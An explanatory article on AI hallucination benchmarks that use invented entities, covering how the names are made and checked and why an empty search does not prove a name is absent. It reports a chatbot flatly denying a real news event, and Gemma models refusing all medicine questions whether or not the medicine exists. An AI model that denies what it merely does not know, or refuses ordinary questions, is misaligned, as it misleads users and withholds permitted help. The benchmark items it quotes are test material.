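# Testing AI with invented entities: how "does not exist" goes out of date, and how to keep it valid

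## What a question about an invented entity tests

A test with invented entities asks an AI model about something the testers made up, such as a disease, a species or a train crash, and records whether the model describes it or declines to. Researchers use these tests to measure how often models make up facts. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains more than 60,000 invented names, and one of its questions asks where the "Delta Air train crash" took place. Jung and Gonen built the name from pieces of real accident names and did not find it anywhere in a very large collection of text. The model Gemma 3 12B placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name, the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Qwen 3 8B replied that there did not appear to be any well-documented event of that name.

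Gemma and Qwen are language models, programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. They learn the patterns from an enormous body of writing called the training corpus. The training cutoff is the date after which little or no text entered the corpus. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model whose corpus stops in that year, and tests it and similar models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models' statistical surprise at the events starts to climb around their cutoff dates. Models' knowledge of the period before the cutoff is also uneven. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes it as solid on well-covered topics and thin on anything rare, recent or niche.

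When a model fills such a gap with made-up detail, as Gemma did, researchers speak of hallucination, a word they define in more than one way. Qwen's reply is an abstention, meaning that it declines to describe the entity. The share of questions about invented entities that a model answers as if the entity were real is its acceptance rate:

acceptance rate = (replies that do not abstain) / (questions asked)

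Jung and Gonen call this figure the hallucination rate, while *HalluLens*, an earlier set of tests by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), calls it the false acceptance rate. It varies widely between models. Across the whole of *PhantomBench*, Gemma 3 12B accepted invented entities 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3%. The rate also depends on how the question is worded. The six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the full set accepted 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% when asked what it meant, which assumes that it exists. All six are small by current standards, so the results are better evidence of how the test behaves than of how the best systems of late 2026 perform.

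Questions about invented entities appeal to testers mainly because they need no answer key. To grade an ordinary factual question, somebody has to know the right answer, and long replies are harder to grade. In another *HalluLens* task, a model splits each reply into separate claims, a search program finds the Wikipedia passages closest to each claim, and a model then compares the two. The question about the Delta crash needs none of this. No detail about the crash can be right, so any information about it is, as Jung and Gonen put it, "hallucination by definition", and the grader only has to decide whether the reply abstains. Bang and colleagues used a language model for this, and its verdicts agreed with human ones 94.77% of the time.

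Invented entities also help testers ask questions whose answers lie outside a model's training corpus. Testers can seldom be sure of this with real subjects, because corpora differ from model to model, so Bang and colleagues used completely invented ones. Results on invented entities may carry over to real but obscure subjects. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, Jung and Gonen found that abstention on invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with abstention on rare real names and 0.322 with abstention on common real names.

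The grade is coarse, though. Jung and Gonen count a reply as abstaining if it suggests a typing error, guesses a meaning from the parts of the name, or even assumes the thing exists but explains that it has no particular date. An abstention can also contain invented claims. Qwen's reply about the Delta crash also mentioned a Delta plane that a derailment near the Atlanta airport had supposedly grounded in 2017. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 17.2% contained false information about something related.

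A model that refused every question would also score a perfect zero. In *HalluLens*, Llama 3.1 8B came close to this, accepting only 13.18% of invented entities but also refusing 83.09% of short questions about facts in Wikipedia. An acceptance rate for invented entities therefore means little without a matching figure for real ones. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison by replacing the real name in a factual question with a fictional one and changing nothing else.

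### Three meanings of "does not exist"

These tests depend on the label "non-existent", which can mean three things. The name may have no referent, meaning that it refers to nothing in the world. It may have no attestation, meaning that there is no dated, recorded evidence that anybody has used it. Or the model may have had no exposure to the name, because no text in its training corpus contains it. All three are true of a name that a tester coins this morning and tells nobody about, so they are easy to confuse, but for other names some may be true while others are not.

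Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that things released a substance called phlogiston as they burned. No such substance exists, but chemists wrote about it for decades, and any large general corpus will contain the word. Sherlock Holmes isn't real either, and far more has been written about him. It would be a bad answer if a model responded that it had no information about Holmes, and a model that places him in Baker Street is not fabricating anything.

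Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, sort entities into real ones, such as penicillin, fictional ones, such as the Millennium Falcon, and made-up ones, such as Orrenhaus Labs. Before they altered it, the model Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real. A model can therefore encounter a name many times in training and still treat what it names as unreal.

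Models also appear to react differently to famous fictions and newly invented entities. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared statements from familiar fiction (the city of Bikini Bottom lies in the Pacific Ocean) with synthetic ones (the city of Norminsk lies in Jamoates). In one experiment, they put 100 such statements before a true statement and asked the model whether the true one was correct. They then counted the true statements that the model accepted without the preamble but not with it. Synthetic statements generally made the model stop accepting more truths than fictional ones did, often over half. So a test set that includes both kinds of entity mixes two different stimuli, which also call for different replies.

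The opposite case is a thing that exists without a record. For example, a repair shop's customers might know it by a name that has never appeared in a directory, in a newspaper or on a web page. A tester who happened to invent the same name would search for it, find nothing and wrongly label it non-existent.

A new product has both a referent and plenty of attestation, and can still be unknown to a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives that model a release date of 1 September 2026 and a training data cutoff of June 2026. News of the launch therefore came too late for the model's own corpus. (Developers can still supply such facts by other routes, for example in the standing instructions that accompany a conversation.)

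Models do confuse "unknown to me" with "not real". In January 2026, hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture, and it replied "That didn't happen". The version *Wired* used had a training cutoff in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days after the raid, because this time it searched the web. CJR blames the erratic use of search more than the old training data, which seems right as a diagnosis of the product. But the wording of the first reply was a separate fault, because a model with no information about an event after its cutoff has no grounds for denying it.

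In theory, the three meanings give eight combinations, but two are impossible because any name in the training corpus is also on record somewhere. The other six call for different replies.

| Referent? | Attested? | In the training corpus? | Example | Right reply without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A name coined for a test | "I know of no such thing" |
| No | Yes | No | A hoax that began after the cutoff | "I know of no such thing" |
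| No | Yes | Yes | Phlogiston, Sherlock Holmes | Describe it, and make clear that it is a discarded theory or a fiction |
| Yes | No | No | The unrecorded repair shop | "I know of no such thing", without denying that it exists |
| Yes | Yes | No | A product launched after the cutoff | The same, adding that it may be too recent |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Penicillin | Answer the question |

The four rows with "no" in the third column look the same to the model, because nothing in its corpus separates the coined name from the repair shop, unless the name itself contains a clue such as an impossible date. The sensible reply to all four is "I don't know", since the model lacks the information to say "there is no such thing". But a test made up only of invented entities gives both replies full marks, so it can catch a model that describes the Delta crash but not one that habitually denies the existence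 of anything missing from its corpus.

The last column changes if the model has a search tool. It should then be able to describe the new product and report the hoax as a hoax. For the coined name, it can add that a search found nothing, but it still won't be able to find the repair shop.

### Hallucination and factuality

What a test's makers count as a hallucination determines which of the three meanings the test needs. The word's older use in the field comes from tasks such as translation and summarising, where the model works from a given text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard definition from that period as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". A chatbot that answers from memory has no provided source, so many researchers compare its answers with the world, or some record of it, instead. *Reliable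 and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls a reply hallucinatory when the probability that it checks out against the user's input or external knowledge falls below a chosen threshold.

In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues instead use "hallucination" only for output that is inconsistent with the training corpus or the user's input, and "factuality" for correctness against established sources about the world. In one of their examples, a model with a September 2023 cutoff is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer is out of date, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it agrees with the training corpus, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. In the reverse example, the user supplies a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they were held. A model that answers "Paris"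 is factually correct but has hallucinated, because it contradicts its input.

Their case for the distinction is partly practical. Teaching a model to abstain when it is unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, whereas giving it documents to consult can correct its facts, so progress on the two needs separate measures. They also argue that the truth about the world can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial, while the training corpus is fixed. But researchers usually cannot inspect the corpus and, as Dies and colleagues note of their own work, have to estimate what a model has seen. One exception is OLMo-7B, which Jung and Gonen included in their tests. Its developers trained it on Dolma, the same public text collection that *PhantomBench* uses to check its names. For most models, testers have to rely on other evidence to infer that an entity is absent from the corpus.

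*HalluLens* makes that inference when it describes Storyhouse, an invented bookshop in Hong Kong, as "nonexistent thus absent from the training data". The inference does not always hold, because people have written about things that do not exist, such as phlogiston. The test needs an entity that nobody has written about. Bang and colleagues look for this by checking their names against a species database, a list of medicines and a web search.

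The choice of standard determines when the label stops being valid. Suppose somebody opens a bookshop called Storyhouse in Hong Kong next spring. If the standard is the training corpus, the label becomes invalid only for newer models whose corpora include the shop. A description from a model with an earlier cutoff is still made up, even if a detail happens to be right. If the standard is the world, the label becomes invalid for all models on opening day, including those whose corpora could not have included the shop.

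Suppose instead that no shop opens, but a web page with false details about one ends up in the training data. A model that repeats those details is factually wrong, but it has not hallucinated as Bang and colleagues define the term in *HalluLens*, because their definition excludes any content that some part of the training data supports.

The training-corpus standard seems the better fit for these questions, which test whether a model detects that it has no information about an entity. Under this standard, the label applies to a particular name and model, so it has to be checked again for each new model. Cutoff dates are of limited help with this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists January 2025 as the developer's date, April 2024 as the model's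 own answer, and February 2023 and December 2024 as the dates its measurements suggest.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to settle the dispute in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* by requiring each test to declare its standard. Their opening case is a model that reads a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address, is asked where he lives, and replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call that a hallucination, while someone who studies factual questions might not. Under their definition, a test must state its reference world, which part of that world the model can see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. Each claim in a reply is then classed as true, false or unknown, and the reply counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

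The "unknown" verdict complicates tests that use invented entities. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a retrieved document states that Freedonia, the country in a Marx Brothers film, is fictional and has no real capital. If a model names a capital, its claim is false, but if it gives the population as two million, its claim is unknown because no document covers the population. By the same reasoning, if a reference source doesn't mention the Delta crash, the location Gemma gives for it is unknown, not false. To conclude that "any detail is a hallucination", a tester has to add a rule that whatever the source omits does not exist, which logicians call a closed-world assumption. This assumption is reasonable for a complete list of species names but much less so for train crashes or bookshops.

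Liu and colleagues accept that open subjects have no complete reference world, and recommend using a bounded and versioned source, such as a particular snapshot of Wikipedia. Following that advice, the label on the Delta crash would be that this string of words, in any of four capitalization patterns, does not occur in version 1.7 of Dolma, whose text ends in 2023. That would remain true if such a crash happened in 2024, or if newspapers had reported an earlier one under another name. There is an arts centre called Storyhouse in Chester, England, so the "non-existent" label on Storyhouse applied only to a bookshop in Hong Kong, as of the day somebody checked in late 2024 or early 2025. "Non-existent" is therefore a claim with a date and a scope, and if a test records neither, later users cannot tell whether the claim still holds.

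## How invented names are made and checked

Test-makers usually create a name and search for it in one automated run, which sets the date and scope of its "non-existent" label. They choose raw material, form a name from it, choose where to search for the name, and keep it if they find nothing. Their choices at each step affect how hard the test is and how much trust the label deserves.

### Names proposed by a language model

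The easiest way to get an invented name is to ask a language model for one. For *HypoTermQA*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) first asked GPT-3.5 for the 20 most popular topics on the internet. The list didn't have to be accurate, because they only wanted topics that were familiar to the model. They then asked for 50 hypothetical terms per topic, each made up of several common words, which gave 1,000 terms. One was "Turbo-jump dribble", a supposed basketball move.

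GPT-3.5 often proposed terms that already existed. To find them, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel searched Google for each term as an exact phrase, using quotation marks, and removed every term that had any results. This removed 210 terms and left 790. Some topics lost more terms than others, leaving between 24 and 50 per topic.

They then paired each surviving term with real ones, because a question about an invented term alone can be easy to recognise as fake. The real terms all had Wikipedia articles. GPT-3.5 suggested some of them, and the rest came from searches for articles with similar titles or opening paragraphs. For "Turbo-jump dribble", the title search found the song "Jump, Jive an' Wail", and the opening-paragraph search found the alley-oop, a real basketball play. Six invented terms had too few similar real terms and were dropped, leaving 784. GPT-3.5 wrote questions linking an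 invented term to a real one, along with control questions containing only real terms, for a total of 19,508 questions.

Bang and colleagues also have models propose names of businesses, events and products for part of *HalluLens*. They noticed that models often recognise their own inventions as unreal, which would make the test easier for the model that wrote it. So they rotate three models (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo), with two proposing names and the third combining them. Each request says what the name is for, such as a café in a particular city or a natural disaster in a particular country. A web search then removes names already in use. One run yields 300 businesses, 300 events and 50 products, and three runs make up the full set of 1,950. This process produced the invented Hong Kong bookshop Storyhouse.

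The model that writes the questions also affects how difficult they are. When Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel had Llama 2 70B write 180 questions, both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored higher on them than on GPT-3.5's questions. GPT-3.5 therefore had no advantage on its own questions, and may have been better at writing hard ones.

### Names assembled from parts of real ones

Other test-makers recombine parts of real names, which needs no language model. This works well for species names because they have a fixed format, a genus such as *Escherichia* followed by a species epithet such as *coli*, so a new pairing looks right at a glance. For the other part of *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues swap words between real names in ITIS, a taxonomic database with more than 145,000 records, and look up the results in the same database. One of the invented names is *Penapis lusitanica*, an animal. They do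 the same with a list of 250,000 medicines. In total, they produce 2,000 names each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines.

For *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues invented 200 microbe names in four sets of 50, ranging from obviously fake to convincing. The first set joins two English words (Blue Apple), and the second joins two Latin words (*Corpus magnum*). The third puts an invented epithet after a real genus (*Escherichia phantasmus*), and the fourth puts a real epithet after an invented genus (*Pseudobacterium coli*). Some of these names contain a hint for anyone who knows a little Latin or Greek, so a model that rejects *phantasmus* may be reacting to the word's meaning rather than to a gap in its knowledge of bacteria.

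*PhantomBench* applies recombination far more widely, with one method for technical terms and another for named things. To make a term, Jung and Gonen's program splits real words at common prefixes and suffixes and joins halves of different words into blends. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". The program then takes a real term of up to four words and replaces half of them, either with a blend or with an ordinary word from another term. "Nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". Other examples are "levamisole dermatitis" and "contempt bonis".

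Names of things often combine a stock phrase with something specific, and the recipe for named things relies on this. In "Geneva International Music Competition", only the first word is specific. Within a category such as historical events, the program treats two- and three-word sequences that recur often ("Battle for") as stock phrases and rarer words ("Wagner") as specific, then joins them into "Battle for Wagner". It removes numbers beforehand and fills in new digits afterwards. Four-digit numbers must begin with 1, 20, 21 or 22, so most look like years. But the rule also allows an event dated 2250, which a model could reject without any knowledge of the subject.

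The raw material for *PhantomBench* includes medical vocabularies, Wikipedia's glossaries of science and 300,000 events from Wikidata, a structured database that is a sister project of Wikipedia. After the check for absence, 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities remain, or 62,411 names in all. (One sentence in the paper gives 25,890 entities, but the numbers in its table add up to 25,510.)

### Names built from letters

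*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, goes below the level of words and imitates the spelling of real names. A program cuts every name in a list into overlapping fragments of two or three letters and counts which fragments follow which. The probability of moving from fragment i to fragment j is

P(j after i) = (times j follows i) / (times any fragment follows i)

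To make a new name, the program picks a fragment that can begin a name, then keeps drawing the next fragment according to these probabilities until it reaches one that can end a name. This kind of process is called a Markov chain.

Suppose the list contains only Minsk, Tomsk and Torino, and the fragments are two letters long. Minsk breaks into *mi, in, ns, sk* and Torino into *to, or, ri, in, no*. Since *in* leads to *ns* in one name and to *no* in the other, the program takes each path half the time. Besides the three originals, it can produce two new names, Torinsk and Mino, each with probability one in six. Torinsk looks convincing, and is one letter away from Turinsk, a real town in Russia. Mino is a real city in Japan.

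With three-letter fragments, the same list yields no new names, because the names on it no longer share a fragment in the middle where the program could switch from one to another. Longer fragments make more natural names but fewer new ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use three letters for cities, medicines, diseases and English nouns, but two for countries, probably because there are only about 200 country names. One of their statements places the city of Staakess in Soldovadago. Norminsk and Jamoates, the invented places in the experiments on belief described earlier, come from the same generator.

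Names like Staakess carry much less information than recombined ones. A model asked about *Escherichia phantasmus* could reasonably infer from its training on *Escherichia* that the microbe is rod-shaped. In *HalluLens*, a Claude model described the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico. The description was fabricated but not random, because the epithet belongs to real plants from Mexico, such as the cactus *Echinocereus brandegeei*.

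### Where test-makers look for a name

Having formed a name, the makers search for it in a list, in a fixed collection of text or on the live web.

| Names | Place searched | Names kept |
|---|---|---|
| Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel: terms proposed by GPT-3.5 | Google, exact phrase | 790 of 1,000, later 784 |
| Bang and colleagues: mixed species and medicines | The lists that supplied the parts | 8,000 |
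| Bang and colleagues: businesses, events, products | The web, through Brave Search | 1,950 |
| Jung and Gonen: terms and entities | Dolma 1.7, exact match | 62,411 |
| Münch and colleagues: microbes | Registries such as NCBI, LPSN and ATCC | 200 |

The most direct check is to look up the invented name in an official or near-complete list of what exists in the domain, such as the registries of bacteria that Münch and colleagues consult. Bang and colleagues consider their lists of species and medicines good enough to skip a web search, and search the web only for businesses, events and products.

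The web covers far more subjects and is up to date, but it changes daily, so nobody can repeat last year's search exactly. A fixed collection of text avoids this problem, because anyone with the same version can repeat the search and should get the same answer. Jung and Gonen use the Dolma corpus, which contains more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 15 sources, including web pages, academic papers, books and computer code. They search it with Infini-gram, which counts how often an exact string occurs. Because Infini-gram is case-sensitive, they look for each name as generated, in capitals, in title case and in lower case, and discard it if any version turns up. But storing the corpus and its index takes a lot of disk space, and for smaller sets they suggest a web search service instead.

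Several checks can also be combined, as Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) did in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They checked the letter-based cities and countries against GeoNames, a geographical database, and then ran targeted web searches. They checked medicines and diseases against biomedical databases and ran a similar search for real-world matches, and they checked nouns against several English word lists. They do not claim that the names are absent from any model's training corpus. They describe the statements only as "intentionally unfamiliar", which seems to be about as much as such checks can establish.

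### How often models accept the names

The three main tests report very different results, partly because they count different things. *HypoTermQA* reports the share of good answers. On questions with an invented term, GPT-3.5 scored 5.72% and Llama 2 70B scored 5.64%. A reply fails if it accepts the invented term, but also if it never mentions the term or wrongly denies that the real term in the question exists, so these scores don't mean that the models accepted 94% of the invented terms. The best result, 11.67%, came from the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, which Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel tested by hand on a smaller sample. That sample has only 60 questions with invented terms, of which ChatGPT got seven right and the runner-up, Orca 2 13B, got five. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

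*HalluLens* reports acceptance rates in the sense used here for 13 models from 2024. Averaged over its two kinds of name, the rates run from 6.88% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86.36% for Mistral 7B. All 13 models accepted more of the mixed names for species and medicines than of the names for businesses, events and products. GPT-4o accepted 65.89% of the mixed names and 18.74% of the others, and Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 60.49% and 13.40%. Bang and colleagues state the opposite in their discussion, but their table clearly shows this pattern. A likely reason is that huge numbers of obscure species have names of exactly this form, so an unfamiliar name gives a model little evidence that the species is invented.

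The two kinds of name put the models in a somewhat different order. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.59, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The mixed names also show that a model can score well without recognising which names are invented. Gemma models refuse to give information about medicines whether or not the medicine exists, so their low acceptance of invented medicines doesn't show whether they can recognise them as invented.

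In *PhantomBench*, six small models accepted invented names about twice as often when asked what the names meant as when asked whether they existed. Jung and Gonen tested a wider range of models on subsets of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. The table gives acceptance rates in per cent for some of these models.

| Model | Terms: "Does it exist?" | Terms: "What does it mean?" | Entities: "Does it exist?" | Entities: "What is it?" |
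|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.83 | 35.00 | 29.33 | 28.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.74 | 33.21 | 22.25 | 33.67 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.06 | 54.77 | 4.68 | 61.51 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.30 | 87.26 | 47.50 | 85.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.34 | 26.42 | 7.41 | 7.92 |

GPT-OSS shows the pattern most clearly. It almost always denies that an invented term exists when asked directly, yet it explains more than half of the terms when the question assumes they exist. The model can evidently detect that the terms are suspect but does not use this ability unless asked directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the same pattern with terms, but it accepts invented entities about equally often under either wording.

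Questions that presuppose a term exists do not always raise the acceptance rate. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 0.94% of the terms when asked for a date, compared with 14.34% for the direct question. Jung and Gonen suggest that asking for a date or place calls for a more constrained answer, while almost any plausible text can serve as a meaning.

Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, acceptance of entities under the "what is it" wording fell from 31.00% at 1.7 billion parameters to 9.92% at 14 billion, then rose to 23.50% at 32 billion. Specialised training also had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B accepted 47.22% of invented medical terms, compared with 90.13% for the general model of the same size. But the legal model SaulLM 7B accepted 89.69% of invented legal terms, compared with 63.79% for the general model it is based on. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

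The overall averages in *PhantomBench* also depend on how the sources are weighted. One medical source supplied 28,347 of the names, or 45%. The published averages weight all 17 sources equally, so 300 invented natural disasters count as much as all of those medical terms. This sensibly stops one vocabulary from dominating, but pooling all the names would give different averages from the same replies.

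Münch and colleagues asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each invented microbe as limited, intermediate or extensive. In two of the three versions of the question, the models could also answer that they had no information. The best models rated their knowledge as intermediate or extensive in at most 0.5% of cases, and the worst did so in about 65%. Counting "limited" as a false claim too widens the range to roughly 0.5% to 92%. Offering a "no information" option makes abstaining easy, so the very low rates don't show that the same models would abstain if a user asked them to describe the microbe.

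### Plausibility and collisions

Test-makers want invented names that a model can't reject by their form alone. A model can reject "Blue Apple" as a bacterium because bacteria don't have names like that, so the rejection doesn't show whether the model recognizes gaps in its knowledge. The more closely an invented name follows the conventions of its field, the more the model has to rely on whether it has seen the name before.

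It is not entirely clear how well the generators achieve this. Jung and Gonen had two people rate 50 terms and 60 entities from 1 to 5, and compared the invented names with rare real ones. Invented terms averaged 3.89 for plausibility and real ones 3.50, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the raters' agreement on the plausibility of terms was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.056, where 1 is perfect agreement), and with so few names the comparison could have detected only a large difference, so the result is weak evidence that the invented terms pass for real.

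The raters agreed more about entities, and they rated invented ones as significantly less specific than real ones (2.64 against 3.62). For example, "triathlon at the Shooting Championships" hardly identifies a particular event. This vagueness may also help to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro so often said that the entities existed. A charitable reader could take the invented "Polish Amarante municipal election" to mean a real election, because Amarante is a town in Portugal that holds municipal elections.

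Plausible names are also more likely to be taken already. A collision occurs when an invented name belongs to something real at the time of the test. Real names follow the conventions of their field, so a generator that follows those conventions more closely is more likely to produce names in use. Mino came out of a list of three cities for this reason, and more than a fifth of GPT-3.5's supposedly hypothetical terms were already on the web.

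Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a program can form a million pairs of genus and epithet, and that 10,000 of them are real species. A random pair then has a 1% chance of being real. The test-maker adds a filter that discards 900,000 odd-looking pairs. It keeps all the real names because they look right, and they now make up 10% of the remaining pairs. If the check for absence catches 95% of real names, it misses 500 with or without the filter. Those 500 are about 0.05% of the names that pass the check without the filter, and about 0.55% with it. A test of 2,000 names would therefore have about one wrong label without the filter and about eleven with it.

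The same arithmetic suggests that longer names would partly solve the problem. Many plausible short city names are already taken, but there are more possible long names, so each is less likely to be in use. A phrase such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" (also from *PhantomBench*) can look ordinary and still be very unlikely to exist. The drawback is that long names contain more meaningful parts. Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a doctor who had never seen the phrase "levamisole dermatitis" would still know what it ought to mean.

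Collisions also depend on how widely the makers search. The letter-based generator produced a medicine called Alumil, which passed the checks for medicines, but Alumil is also a Greek manufacturer of aluminium products. The label "no such medicine" can still hold if the question says "the medicine Alumil", but "What is Alumil?" has a correct answer.

### Dropping names that a model believes

Some researchers also ask a model about the candidates and remove any that it treats as real. Nutter and colleagues did this in their study of how further training blurs a model's distinction between real and unreal things. They first searched the web for each made-up name and found no matching entity. They then tested all 156 candidates, real, fictional and made-up, on the unaltered versions of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, and required each model to place every candidate on the correct side of 50%. Qwen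 placed them all correctly, but Llama misplaced five, four of them made-up names, and Nutter and colleagues excluded all five.

They chose the questions in a similar way, keeping the seven of 15 candidate wordings that separated real entities from unreal ones by more than 50 percentage points in both models. "Is X real or imaginary? It is" separated the two groups by 92.3 points in Qwen, while the opening "In truth, X is" did not separate them at all.

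This selection is reasonable for Nutter and colleagues' purpose. They want to know how far a model moves from its starting point, so they need names and questions on which the starting point is clear. But the selection would be circular as a way of building a test of acceptance. They began with 51 made-up names and ended with 47. If we count a name as accepted when the model is more than 50% sure that it is real, Llama accepted four of the original 51 (7.8%) and none of the remaining 47. The improvement comes entirely from deleting the names that Llama accepted. The selection would also distort comparisons, because a third model that had no part in it would still face the names that it finds hardest.

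Deleting every made-up name that a model treats as real can also remove good test items. The model may treat the name as real because it is convincing, which makes it one of the most useful items in the set. Or the name may have appeared in the model's training corpus, in which case the web search missed something and the label is wrong. A second, more thorough search might let the tester tell these cases apart, and if it found no earlier use of the name, the name could stay in the test.

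## Why finding no match does not prove absence

When a search for a name returns nothing, either nobody has used the name or the search has missed it. Test-makers sometimes write as if only the first were possible. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel write that the hypothetical term in their opening example "confirms the absence of the term in the training dataset". But their check was a Google search, and Google's index is not GPT-3.5's training corpus. Jung and Gonen call non-existence "verifiable by construction" in one part of their paper, but correctly concede in another that their set "may still include concepts that exist but were not captured in the corpus". Some simple statistics give a rough idea of how strong the evidence from an empty search is.

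### What zero hits can rule out

Suppose that a name occurs in a fraction p of all documents, and that a corpus contains N documents drawn independently at random. Each document lacks the name with probability 1 − p, so the chance that they all lack it is

P(no hits) = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

where the approximation holds for small p. The higher p is, the less likely an empty search becomes, so an empty search counts against high values of p. By the usual convention, we rule out any value that would have produced an empty search less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pN) to 0.05 gives pN = 2.996, so the highest value of p that survives is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

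If a name has no hits in a corpus of three billion documents, which is Dolma's order of magnitude, we can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one document in a billion. But if the web has 100 billion pages, as many as 100 of them could still contain the name. In general, a collection k times as large as the one searched could hold up to about 3k documents with the name. Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models, which Jung and Gonen tested, on about 36 trillion tokens, nearly 16 times as many as Dolma contains. By this rule, a name with no hits in Dolma could appear in as many as 47 documents in Qwen 3's training corpus.

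These are upper limits, and most invented names will fall far below them. But a test-maker with thousands of names also needs to know how often the search misses a rare real name. It misses a name 5% of the time if the expected number of documents containing it in the corpus is three, 37% if the number is one, and 90% if it is 0.1. So the search reliably removes well-known names but lets through most of the very obscure ones, and obscure names far outnumber well-known ones.

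The limit is higher for real text because documents are not independent. A village festival might have fifty pages on one local website and none anywhere else. Suppose documents come in groups of 100, and either all or none of the documents in a group contain the name. Three billion documents then count as only 30 million independent ones, and the limit rises from one in a billion to one in ten million.

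A corpus is also not a random sample of everything people have written. Dolma's builders kept English web pages, dropped pages that failed their quality rules and removed duplicates. If a name occurs only in the kinds of text they left out, a search of Dolma will never find it, however large Dolma is, so the 3/N bound doesn't apply to that name.

### Words seen once and words never seen

The rule of three deals with one name at a time. A related method estimates how much of a whole class of names, such as place names, a collection has missed. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea that Alan Turing had during their wartime codebreaking. The Good–Turing estimate uses the words that occur exactly once, which often make up around half of the distinct words in a body of text. If n₁ names occur once, and the collection contains T mentions of names in total, then

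chance that the next mention is of an unseen name ≈ n₁ / T

If you remove one mention from the collection, its name will still occur in the rest unless that was its only occurrence. The share of mentions whose names would be new to the rest of the collection is therefore n₁/T, and the next mention from the same source should have a new name about as often.

Suppose a collection has ten million mentions of places, and 200,000 places occur only once. About 2% of further mentions will then be of places that the collection doesn't contain. Each of these places is rare, but there are a great many of them. If n₂ names occur twice, n₃ three times and so on, doubling the collection should add about

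n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ + …

new names. With 67,000 places seen twice, 33,000 three times, 20,000 four times and a similar decline after that, the sum comes to about 155,000. A program that imitates the spelling of real place names can easily produce one of these by accident, and a search of the original collection would not catch it. The estimate also assumes that the new text resembles the old. A collection of English web pages can't tell us how many unseen names there are in Polish parish records.

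Dictionaries are an even weaker check because they omit many well-attested words. Michel, Shen and colleagues (2011), in *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books*, counted words in about five million scanned books and looked up samples in the *Oxford English Dictionary* and Merriam-Webster's unabridged dictionary. They estimated that standard references leave out 52% of the English words used in books. Both dictionaries covered common words very well, but 67% of words that occurred between one and ten times per billion were in neither. The undocumented words included "aridification" and "deletable". The comparison excluded proper nouns, so the 52% doesn't apply to names of people or places, but a test-maker learns little from failing to find a rare technical term in a dictionary.

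### How a search misses a name that is there

Infini-gram, the program that Jung and Gonen used, works from a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows each one. All occurrences of a string are therefore next to each other in the list, so the program can find and count them quickly. The list is several times the size of the corpus. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) store a sample of the list and a compressed rearrangement of the text, from which their program can work out the rest of the list. This cuts the index to 44% of the size of the corpus. They offer free searches of about 46 terabytes of text, which largely removes the storage problem that Jung and Gonen mention. The most recent part is 28 terabytes from early 2025, taken from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that totals about 1,000 terabytes.

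Searching a larger index still finds only exact matches. The original Infini-gram first splits text into tokens, and the split can depend on whether a word follows a space or an opening bracket, so it can miss some occurrences. Xu and colleagues' version avoids this problem by searching the raw bytes, but a search for a name with a straight apostrophe will still miss the same name with a curly one, because the two are different bytes. Jung and Gonen tried four capitalization patterns for each name and no other variations. The names in this table all come from *PhantomBench*, and Jung and Gonen's search would not have matched the forms on the right.

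| Difference | Name searched for | Form that a document might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | Ava Tropical depression | Tropical Depression Ava |
| Added word | Octave of Florian | Octave of Saint Florian |
| Spelling | hemophilia lymphoma | haemophilia lymphoma |
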